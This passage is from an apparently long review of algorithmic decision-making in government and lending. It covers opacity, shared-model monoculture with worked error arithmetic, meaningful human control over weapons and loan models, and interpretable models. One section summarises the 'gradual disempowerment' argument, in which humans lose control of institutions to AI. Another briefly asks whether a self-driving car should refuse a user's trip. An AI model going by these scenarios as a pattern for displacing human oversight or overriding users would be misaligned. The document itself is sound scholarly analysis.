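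Chomanski is more persuasive about the cost of understanding. Suppose a city must consult residents before it changes a law, but holds the meeting somewhere reachable only by helicopter. Anyone may attend, but few can afford to. Similarly, anyone may read published code, but few can afford the training if understanding it requires expensive training. If the system decides about poverty relief, the people who could afford the training are not the ones it affects, so they have little reason to take it. On this argument, a government cannot claim that its decisions are comprehensible just because it has published the code.

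Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes government less legitimate only when it leads to violations of rights or of obligations to the public. For example, if a benefits office cannot say why it stopped a payment, the claimant may lose any real chance to appeal. A program that times traffic lights could be just as opaque without depriving anyone of anything they were owed. This seems right, and it explains why people worry about some opaque systems but not others.

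Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have these duties in the way human rulers do, and concludes that critics of algocracy need new arguments. But the benefits office still has these duties when it buys software. As long as officials choose the system and can withdraw it, critics can direct the old arguments at the officials.

Officials could try to meet their duties by telling people what they would have to change to get a different result, or by making the system transparent. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that both approaches promise to empower individuals but leave them problematically dependent on others, such as AI experts and officials. Pamuk would rather have officials justify the whole system to the public. Kroll wants something similar from operators, but he mostly has expert reviewers in mind.

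Some losses would occur even if everyone understood the software perfectly. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) points out that officials with different judgements and incentives contest decisions within government offices, and that a liberal state depends on this capacity for resistance. An official may stall an order that seems cruel or illegal, but even a program of five readable lines will carry it out. The danger here comes from the state no longer needing its staff's cooperation.

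### When everyone uses the same rule

In private markets, people who get a bad decision from one firm can usually go to another. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that having this option matters more than whether the decision made sense.

Creel and Hellman begin with a manager who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces. Most people would call this arbitrary. Since the manager does follow a rule, they think the best interpretation of "arbitrary" here is that the rule does not serve the manager's own aims, because shoelaces have nothing to do with being good at the job. But then the rejected applicant is complaining that the manager had a duty to pursue the manager's own interests more efficiently, and it is hard to see why anyone would owe an applicant that.

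They allow exceptions. An employer who has announced the criteria may have to keep to them, and criminal courts owe defendants accuracy. Refusing people because of their race wrongs them, but not because it is arbitrary, since it would still be wrong if race predicted something the employer cared about.

Suppose a bank's records include a handful of Williams College graduates who all happened to default. A model trained on these records might refuse every Williams graduate. The graduates can borrow elsewhere if only one bank uses the model, but if every bank does, they cannot get a loan at all. Losing so many opportunities is serious enough to need a justification, and the banks have none, because the rule doesn't even make them money.

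So an accurate rule can wrong people too. If the rule increases profits, the banks have some justification for using it, but Creel and Hellman think that justification may be too weak when the rule shuts a person out of a whole market. They also note that the usual statistical tests of fairness can miss the problem. A model could have the same error rates for men and women, and for every ethnic group, while every bank refused the same individuals.

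Operators can share a rule just by buying from the same vendor. Creel and Hellman cite an article reporting that more than a third of the Fortune 100 screened job candidates with the same product, HireVue, in 2021. British financial firms also buy many of their most important AI systems from outside suppliers.

Different vendors may also train on the same data. Developers have trained medical deep learning models disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. One model that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE" on scans from portable machines, which the hospital used on patients who were more likely to have the disease. A rival firm training on the same scans could easily have built a model with the same flaw.

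All of this could happen with a transparent model. Even if every bank published the rule about Williams graduates, those graduates still couldn't borrow. Opacity mainly delays discovery of the pattern, because banks and applicants see only their own refusals.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the applicants who would have repaid. A sound applicant who tries all ten gets two refusals on average. How the lenders make their decisions doesn't change that average, but it enormously affects how many sound applicants get no offer at all.

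| How the ten lenders decide | Sound applicants refused by all ten | Out of a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten models with independent errors | 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million | Probably nobody |
| Ten different models that struggle with the same people | About 1 in 29 | 35,000 |
| Two models with independent errors, each used by five lenders | 0.2², or 1 in 25 | 40,000 |
| One model | 1 in 5 | 200,000 |

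In the second row, one sound applicant in ten has an unusual record, perhaps because she has just moved from abroad. Each model refuses 90% of these applicants and about 12% of other sound applicants, or about 20% overall. The chance that all ten models refuse someone with an unusual record is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so all ten refuse about 3.5% of all sound applicants. Even though the lenders use ten separate models from ten vendors, all ten refuse about 340,000 times as many sound applicants as they would if their errors were independent.

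Human loan officers don't make fully independent errors either, because they look at the same credit file and share some of the same prejudices. A fair comparison would be between how much the officers' errors overlap and how much the models' do, and nobody can work out either from a single lender's error rate.

Independent errors also have a drawback. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly approves 20% of the applicants who will default. If the errors are independent, 89% of those applicants can get a loan from at least one lender (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If all ten lenders use the same model, only 20% can. Independent errors give sound borrowers another chance at a loan, but they also let more people take on debts they can't pay.

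Lenders may have good reasons of their own to share a model. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan worked out the theory of algorithmic monoculture, in which many operators use the same or similar models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports their result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than it would be with noisier evaluators who judge independently. Each bank could know this and still buy the popular model, because switching to a less accurate one would hurt the bank and barely help applicants.

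Creel and Hellman favour breaking up the dominant vendor, which might help, but they also propose randomisation because rival models may share errors. Suppose two models each make one mistake in a pool of 1,000 job applicants. One wrongly rejects Alice, and the other wrongly rejects Juan, who is equally well qualified. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the models at random for each decision, Alice and Juan both get interviews at about half the firms, and employers make no more mistakes on average.

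How much randomising helps depends on how differently the models err. Randomising among models that all overlook Alice would not help her. In the loan example, if five equally good models each wrongly refused a different fifth of the sound applicants, random choice would return the share refused everywhere to one in ten million. But if all five misjudged the same recent immigrants, most of the problem would remain.

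### How much models err alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this for more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. This matters because two good models will often agree just by being right.

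On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

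Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, though, even if they share no data or code. Suppose one of the three wrong answers attracts three quarters of all errors, while the other two attract an eighth each. When two models err independently, they will choose the same wrong answer 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² of the time, or about 59%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of monoculture can virtually disappear depending on how the analyst defines independence and which models and questions they include.

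This is a good reason to be careful about the causes. The cause matters less to a person whom every firm rejects, since she is no better off if the models all failed because her case was hard. But it affects the remedy, because buying from more vendors will not help much if the cases themselves are hard.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with 60 real CVs, 30 job descriptions and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the job. If 20 firms chose at random, each applicant would have only a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview. These figures don't account for suitability, and some of the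 people who got no interview were presumably unsuitable.

In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of the 60 applicants, so 30 people got jobs whatever the models did. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better, because the favourites received many offers and could choose. Applying to many firms also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. That helps people who have little time to apply for jobs. For the firms, sharing a single model was the worst of the arrangements based on language models, because it made them less likely to hire the best candidates.

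These benefits probably don't carry over to loans. A firm with one vacancy that loses its favourite candidate hires the next one, but a bank that wrongly refuses a sound borrower doesn't have to lend to anyone in her place.

Errors overlap even more when operators use copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had language models forecast the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions and found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model. The usual formula for how many independent forecasters a group of *N* is worth is

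*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation. For ten agents this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, which was no better than a single agent at 70.2%. An agency that asks ten copies of a model to check each other's decisions should not expect much more from them than from one.

### Losing influence by degrees

Ten lenders who buy the same model can each act sensibly and still together exclude people none of them meant to exclude. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

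They argue that economies and governments serve human interests partly because these systems cannot run without humans. Companies need workers, who can strike or leave. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a government that treats them badly enough will struggle to function. People also exert control deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but this works better when those in power need their cooperation.

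If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, every company and government has a reason to replace people, because one that refuses may fall behind its rivals. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies instead of wages has less reason to care what its citizens want. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, since companies with more money can buy more influence over the law. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way. No AI system would have to seek power, and there might never be a single event alarming enough to make people stop.

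This argument rests mainly on dependence and competition. People matter less to institutions that no longer need them, and competition pushes institutions to stop needing them. Opacity plays a smaller part. People who cannot follow how AI systems run a market or draft a regulation will find it harder to notice their influence shrinking, but a clerk who understands exactly how a program does her job can still lose the job and whatever bargaining power came with it.

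It is unclear how closely people's influence depends on their usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a lot of political power in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while officials, soldiers and taxpayers insist on it, and that AI would replace these people. No country has tested this, so the argument has to rely on analogies, such as to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

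Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Many public decisions, such as whether a family needs help, are open-ended. Their view doesn't depend on opacity either, since an agency has to rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff even for software that anyone can read.

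If they are right, societies have more time than the models' abilities suggest. They want people to use that time to reform institutions and make society more resilient. More time alone does not resolve the concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual process. For example, a benefits office that replaces its caseworkers over fifteen years instead of three still ends up with nobody who can do the work by hand.

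The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions can choose to keep people in positions of real authority when it would be cheaper not to. Competition makes that hard for a bank, but it is easier for a benefits office, whose claimants have no rival office to go to. Danaher thinks the state owes people more than a bank does because they have no alternative to it. That lack of an alternative also means the state can better afford to provide what it owes.

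## Whether control requires understanding how the model works

An official can still hold their post and sign a decision but lose control of it if they don't know what the software behind it is doing. People disagree about how much the official has to know. Much of the argument is about the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from a campaign against autonomous weapons.

### What the campaigners asked for

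In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had been less definite in 2011, when it described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war. The British NGO Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the minister's promise needed to be explained in more detail. Someone always sets the parameters of a mission, and the NGO thought that was clearly not enough human control.

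Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator should know about the target area, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon, and why the system has suggested a particular target. The operator must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate.

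Knowing why the system suggested a target seems to require some insight into how it works. But Article 36 also discussed automatic weapons already in service, such as anti-missile systems on ships. The usual defence of these weapons is that the crew know what triggers the sensor and decide where and for how long to leave the weapon on. On this view, they don't need to follow each calculation because they limit the situations the weapon can encounter.

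The phrase soon spread without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people might now mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. Roff and Moyes tried to define the phrase more fully in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting in April 2016. They argued that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. They wrote that control improves if the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, if users have accurate information and can intervene in time, and if someone is accountable. By "transparent" they meant that a user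 could, if necessary, question the system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions. Because they listed these as things that enhance control, the list does not settle whether a predictable system that nobody can question is under enough control.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wrote that policymakers and designers still had no detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant. They took one from the philosophy of free will, where people have long asked what kind of control makes someone responsible for an action. In 1998, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza called this kind of control *guidance control* and divided it into two parts.

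First, the process leading to the action must respond to reasons in a wide enough range of circumstances. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees someone in the street who needs help. He knows he ought to go out, but his phobia keeps him indoors. His own mind causes him to stay, but it isn't responding to the reason he recognises. Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons belong to whoever did the brainwashing.

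Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act. They turn each part of guidance control into a condition that the people and machines must meet as a whole.

The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. This idea of responding comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In one example, a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and turns off the television, convinced that Federer has won. In fact, it has started to rain and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer does win later, so the viewer's belief is true, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Similarly, a system that correctly reports no children near a target is tracking the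 facts only if it would have reported children had there been any. It must also change its behaviour when such a fact gives people a reason to call off the attack.

The *tracing condition* requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. When machines are involved, responsibility may trace back to somebody else. A pilot who made all the proper checks still has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so the fault may be theirs.

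A single person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody is in control in this case, because no one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good results. A commander who uses a weapon because they know it cannot comply with the laws of war has control, even though the result is a war crime.

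### The loan under each kind of opacity

Suppose first that the vendor's model is the five-weight table and the vendor won't show it to the bank. Secrecy doesn't change how the formula behaves, so it still takes 40 points off for each missed payment. But if one of the missed payments in the applicant's file belongs to somebody else, the formula responds correctly to her file while the system as a whole, including whoever matched the names, fails to respond to the facts about her. The bank also can't show that the score tracks anything until it tests the model or gets the table.

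Tracing fails here much as it did with the weapon. The developer understands the formula but thinks the bank answers for refusals, while the managers expect to answer for them but have seen only a report on accuracy. The managers might argue that they were "in the position to understand" because they could have insisted on the table before signing the contract, and the definition does allow that argument. The vendor could still solve most of the problem by sending them a single page.

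Now suppose the model is a large network, and the vendor has given the bank everything, but still nobody can say why the applicant scored 392. Neither condition explicitly requires understanding the inner calculation. The bank could use pairs of files that differ in one detail, as an auditor would, to check that the score changes when the reasons for lending change and stays the same when they don't. If the model passes this test in a wide range of cases, the bank has good evidence that it tracks those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for models that are right only most of the time, and how often they must be right depends on their purpose.

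A manager who supervised those tests, knew the model's weaknesses, such as poor performance on self-employed applicants, and accepted responsibility for using it could meet the tracing condition too. If the bank had run no tests, nobody would know what the model could and couldn't do, so tracing would fail even if the model happened to be excellent.

This assumes that knowing how a system behaves counts as understanding it. Kroll would mostly agree, since he counts measured behaviour as one of two kinds of understanding. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) asks whether knowing the system's behaviour is enough or whether someone needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about this so that people can adapt it to different settings.

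Kozlovski discusses a case from a 2022 paper by Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a hiring manager, rejects an applicant, April, on the recommendation of an accredited black-box system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to believe it is not. Kozlovski thinks Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination and cannot explain it. Baum and colleagues propose that such systems should remedy this by giving reasons, as human experts do. Kozlovski also quotes Santoni de Sio, who wrote in 2024 that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary to close gaps in responsibility.

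Both have a point. The company could have found the bias without knowing how the model worked, by comparing its recommendations for similar applicants of different races. Someone at the company would then have known about the problem and could fairly have been blamed for ignoring it. But Herbert could not have learned from the comparison alone whether the bias was the reason April didn't get the job.

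### What tests miss

The argument for examining how a model works starts from the limits of testing. Suppose experts check the model's scores on 3,000 files, drawn at random from last year's applicants, and find no serious mistakes. If the model got one in 1,000 such files badly wrong, the chance of finding no serious mistakes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the bank can be fairly confident that the model gets fewer than one in 1,000 such files badly wrong.

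But if one applicant in 2,000 has recently moved from abroad, the sample will probably include only one or two of them. There is about a 22% chance (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰) that it will include none, and the bank would then find no errors for this group even if the model misjudged every such applicant. The bank also learns little from the test about next year's applicants if they differ from last year's. With the five-weight table, an officer can work out how the formula would treat an applicant unlike anyone the bank has seen.

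People also need some idea of when a system will fail to keep it out of those situations. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives the example of an opaque program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human then checks the video, they can correct the mistake. If the program controls a weapon, its users would have to prevent such mistakes by restricting where and when they deploy it, which they may be unable to do if they don't know what causes the mistakes.

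A system may also be right for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow as a failure of tracking, because it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Ferreira's *Inscrutable processes* mentions programs for diagnosing skin cancer that associated cancer with a ruler in the photograph, since people more often put rulers next to lesions that turn out to be cancerous. More photographs from the same source would not expose either mistake, because snow would keep appearing with wolves and rulers with cancerous lesions.

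A photograph of a husky in the snow would expose a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow in the background. Testers can run this check without examining the network's internals, but they have to think of snow first. Examining the internals is one of the best ways to find out which cases to test. This seems to me the best argument for understanding how a model works, but it doesn't show that control requires that understanding, because tests can establish control if they cover the right cases.

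### Horses, staff and courts

People direct many things they can't inspect. A rider can guide a horse without knowing anything about its neurons, and a manager can direct staff without reading their minds. *Practical Judgment* compares a skilled user of an opaque system to an animal handler, who learns to read small signs of what the animal is about to do.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that the reasons officials give for a decision do not reveal the process that led to it. Chomanski makes the same point about judges. This weakens the contrast critics draw between neural networks and human deciders, who can give reasons. When people judge whether someone will reoffend or repay a loan, they rely heavily on hunches and first impressions. One researcher quoted in the paper says that a well-groomed young applicant has a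 better chance with a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke".

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think the explanation should resemble those people give each other, which are usually a few sentences about the considerations that mattered most. They argue that demanding to see the "innards" of a program applies a double standard, because nobody asks a judge for a brain scan. Three experiments reported by Bonezzi (2022) suggest that people do demand less transparency from human deciders than from algorithms, but they don't show whether this difference is justified.

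Ferreira argues that following guidance one doesn't understand can be a positive good. If people followed only guidance they understood, they could achieve only what they could work out for themselves. A child may avoid a hot stove because she knows it burns, which Ferreira calls *knowing conformity*, or because her parents told her to, which is *mere conformity*. She escapes the burn either way. A bank manager who follows a program's risk ratings for small businesses shows mere conformity. The manager wants to lend to firms that will repay, and the program may help by weighing customer reviews and many other details that no manager could combine. Courts do something similar when they adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, sometimes because they lack the expertise to judge it.

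Ferreira assumes that the guidance works, and compares following it with having no reliable method. A bank usually has another option, a model its staff can read. If that model predicts nearly as well, the bank loses little by using it.

Ferreira also concedes that people who don't understand guidance are bad at extending it to new cases. A manager who notices that customer reviews affect the rating, and wrongly concludes that they determine it, will overrate firms with happy customers and poor prospects. Following guidance without understanding it is also not enough where understanding is part of the purpose, as in education and, some argue, legal judgments. Danaher would add many other public decisions.

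### Where the comparison breaks down

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it equally safe to rely on. Human thought processes evolved slowly and are much the same across people, so people know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. In Hill's extreme example, no human official would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, which some theorists fear a powerful AI might do. A more ordinary example is that a model may discriminate in ways nobody has thought of, whereas people have learned to look for the forms that human racism takes. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain kinds of situation.

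The horse is a poor comparison for the same reason. Riders have generations of experience with what frightens horses, and a horse often shows that it is about to bolt. A score of 392 from a simple scoring model looks the same whether the applicant resembles ten thousand past borrowers or none. The vendor can also replace the model overnight, and what the officers had learned about its behavior may no longer apply.

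Ferreira acknowledges another difference between staff and a model. A manager can, at least in principle, discuss a decision with the employee who made it. The employee can also take responsibility for the decision, which a scoring model cannot do.

Still, Hill's argument supports more testing as well as more transparency. If people can tolerate human opacity because they know from long experience what to expect, a bank can gain some experience of a model too, provided the vendor stops changing it and the applicants stay much the same. The comparison with human deciders is fairly good for a fixed model that handles familiar cases, but bad for one that the vendor retrains every month. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a trace of every calculation would rarely help anyone. But if human reasons are as unreliable as they say, that is also a reason to check human decisions more closely.

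### The operator, the reviewer and the applicant

How much anyone needs to understand also depends on what they are trying to control.

As operator, the bank wants control over the system, which means deciding whether to use the model, for which loans, and when to stop. To decide, it needs to know how well the model works, for whom, and under what conditions. It can learn most of that by testing.

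The loan officer reviewing the model's outputs is supposed to have control over each case, and error rates don't help much with that. If the model is wrong about 15% of applicants, an officer with 200 files knows that about 30 of the outputs are wrong, but not which 30. To find them, the officer needs either evidence the model didn't have or a reason for the score that they can check against the file. How well reviewers do even with such help is an empirical question. A bank could have firm control over its system while the officer who signs the refusals has almost no control over individual refusals.

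Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opacity can take away an applicant's control over her own life even when a system makes no mistakes. Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job using a questionnaire. Careful studies have shown that no team of humans or other program would choose better. The public trusts it, rejected candidates can ask for another review, and the government takes responsibility for any errors. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades, spend a year abroad or keep her role in the student union, so she can't plan for the career she wants.

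Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its outputs. Grasping a cause means knowing how the output would change if that cause changed and the others did not. People can learn this from inputs and outputs without inspecting the model's internals. The applicant can use the fact that she would have scored 402 with one fewer credit application, but not the fact that one node in a network activated another. The bank can find that score by changing her file and running the model again, even if nobody can interpret the model.

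Vaassen warns against telling people only about the smallest change that would have altered the decision, because a change that is small by a program's measure may be hard for a particular person. One applicant could easily pay off a credit card but can't stay in her job another year, and another is in the opposite position. The bank should therefore offer several options. Vaassen would ask the same of a human committee, which avoids a double standard.

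The argument is strongest for decisions that people can prepare for. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, but she could learn that it stops counting after two years. Her control also depends on how long the bank keeps its rule. A lender that retrains its model every month may give her accurate advice that no longer applies by the time she has followed it.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, and Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that "reasons" could mean two things. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, that belief and wish are her *motivating* reason. If it isn't going to rain, no fact counts in favour of taking the umbrella, so she has no *normative* reason to take it. Engineers who apply the theory have mostly designed for people's intentions and plans, which are close to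 motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks they should design for normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the tracking condition are about responding to good reasons.

The difference would matter to the bank if its managers wanted customers who often pay late, and so owe fees, but rarely default. A model that found such people would respond perfectly to the managers' motives, but on Veluwenkamp's reading that would not be enough for tracking.

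This reading seems to imply that a commander who deliberately uses an unlawful weapon lacks meaningful control over the attack, which is awkward in a theory meant to show that such people are responsible. Kozlovski gives the example of a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will gamble away their child's college fund. There are strong reasons against the trip, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse.

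Veluwenkamp also argues that the theory depends on a disputed view in ethics. Many consequentialists think everyone has the same basic reasons, namely to bring about the best results. If they are right, a system that responds to those reasons responds to everyone's equally, and the tracking condition can't help identify who is responsible for the system.

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal, since a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't decide the matter. The bank may face a similar choice between a model that refuses fewer good borrowers and one that leads fewer people into debts they can't pay. Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track and finds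 that none deals with such cases. The program will produce a score regardless. Somebody at the bank made the choice, though a cut-off of 400 makes it look as though the reasons had settled it, and the tracing condition gives that person a reason to admit having chosen.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, raises a more practical complaint from engineering, that interpretations of meaningful human control have diverged as the idea has spread from weapons to self-driving cars and surgical robots. Calvert and colleagues have proposed a way to score how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert, and Calvert now offers a general framework for any field. A bank that adopted the framework would still have to decide which reasons its model should respond to, and how reliably.

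### Judgement in place of understanding

Some people will have to decide whether to use an opaque system before philosophers agree on whether control requires understanding. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* advises against using one unless it clearly improves results or saves effort. The paper treats judgement as a limited resource. A commander facing attacks on several fronts, for example, will tire and start to make mistakes. If no simpler system or colleague can take over some of the work, she may do better to let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles and save her judgement for harder decisions.

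She then has to limit where, when and against what the system operates. According to the paper, this takes at least a minimal understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it might make, and anyone without that understanding should not deploy it. This requirement is close to the first half of the tracing condition, even though the paper is fairly sympathetic to opaque systems. A bank that followed this advice might use its model only for car loans of up to £10,000 to the kinds of applicants it had tested the model on, and give the remaining applications to an officer with time to read them.

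According to the paper, people will also "get to know" a system by working with it, as handlers do with animals. That works only if they find out about its mistakes. People notice when an interceptor misses a missile, but a bank's wrongful refusals stay hidden. Years of working with the model may make the officer more confident without making them any better at spotting its errors. If, as the paper argues, good judgement can't be reduced to rules, other people will also find it hard to check whether the officer has it. The bank could help by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse and showing its officers who repaid.

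## Whether accurate models must be unreadable, and how far their insides can be read

A bank has to take this trouble only because it uses a model its staff can't read. The usual justification is that such models predict better. This is hard to dispute for language models, since nobody has a readable program that can draft a ruling from a hearing transcript. For credit and reoffending scores, the gain in accuracy is often small and sometimes zero.

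### Models for tables of data

Decisions about credit, bail and benefits mostly start from a table with one row per person and one column per fact. People chose the columns, so a column such as "missed payments" has a meaning before any program processes it, unlike a single pixel of a photograph.

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that operators should use readable models for such decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The paper, published in a journal in 2019, is probably still the best-known statement of this view. Many explanations of a black box come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation always gave the same answer as the original, a bank could use the imitation instead. If the two agree for only 90% of applicants, the explanations for the other 10% describe a calculation with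 a different result.

This objection applies more to some methods than to others. The Shapley explanations that many British financial firms use divide up the model's actual score, so the parts always add up to that score.

Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. On tables with meaningful columns, she wrote, complicated and simple models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data properly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case, and adds that machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing adverts, where mistakes do little harm, and that most people who use it never try to build a readable model. For high-stakes decisions, according to the paper, "it is unclear that it is ever actually necessary" to use a black box.

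The most famous evidence comes from *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested the COMPAS score on the records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, which comes with a 137-item questionnaire, correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years about 65% of the time. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. A more flexible model with seven features did no better.

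This comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks, because COMPAS was a trade secret and outsiders didn't know how complicated its formula was. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* counts proprietary models as black boxes too, which mixes Pasquale's kind of opacity with Burrell's. The comparison does show that the secrecy didn't bring defendants more accurate predictions. Every model's predictions were wrong for about a third of defendants, presumably because the data leave out much of what leads someone to reoffend.

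Rudin reported similar accuracy from three rules. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A reader can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women and can object to it, which a defendant couldn't do if a rule like that were part of an undisclosed formula.

### Many models that fit equally well

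Rudin had a reason to expect readable models to do well in general. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Suppose *f*\* is the best model of some family and *L* measures a model's error. The *Rashomon set* then contains every model *f* in the family for which

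*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the operator is prepared to ignore. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read.

Suppose the bank tests two models on 10,000 past loans. They make the same prediction for 9,400 borrowers and opposite predictions for the other 600. Of those 600, the first model is right about 310 and the second about 290, so the first is more accurate by 0.2 percentage points. If the two were equally good, the first would be right about 300 of these borrowers on average, with a standard deviation of √(600 × ½ × ½), or about 12, so chance could easily produce a result of 310. If the second model is a short table of points, the bank has no good evidence that it would lose accuracy by using it.

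In this example, the bank's choice of model decides the result for 600 people, though neither model is more accurate. Anyone refused could fairly ask why the bank chose that model. A readable model doesn't remove that problem, but it lets them see what the choice was.

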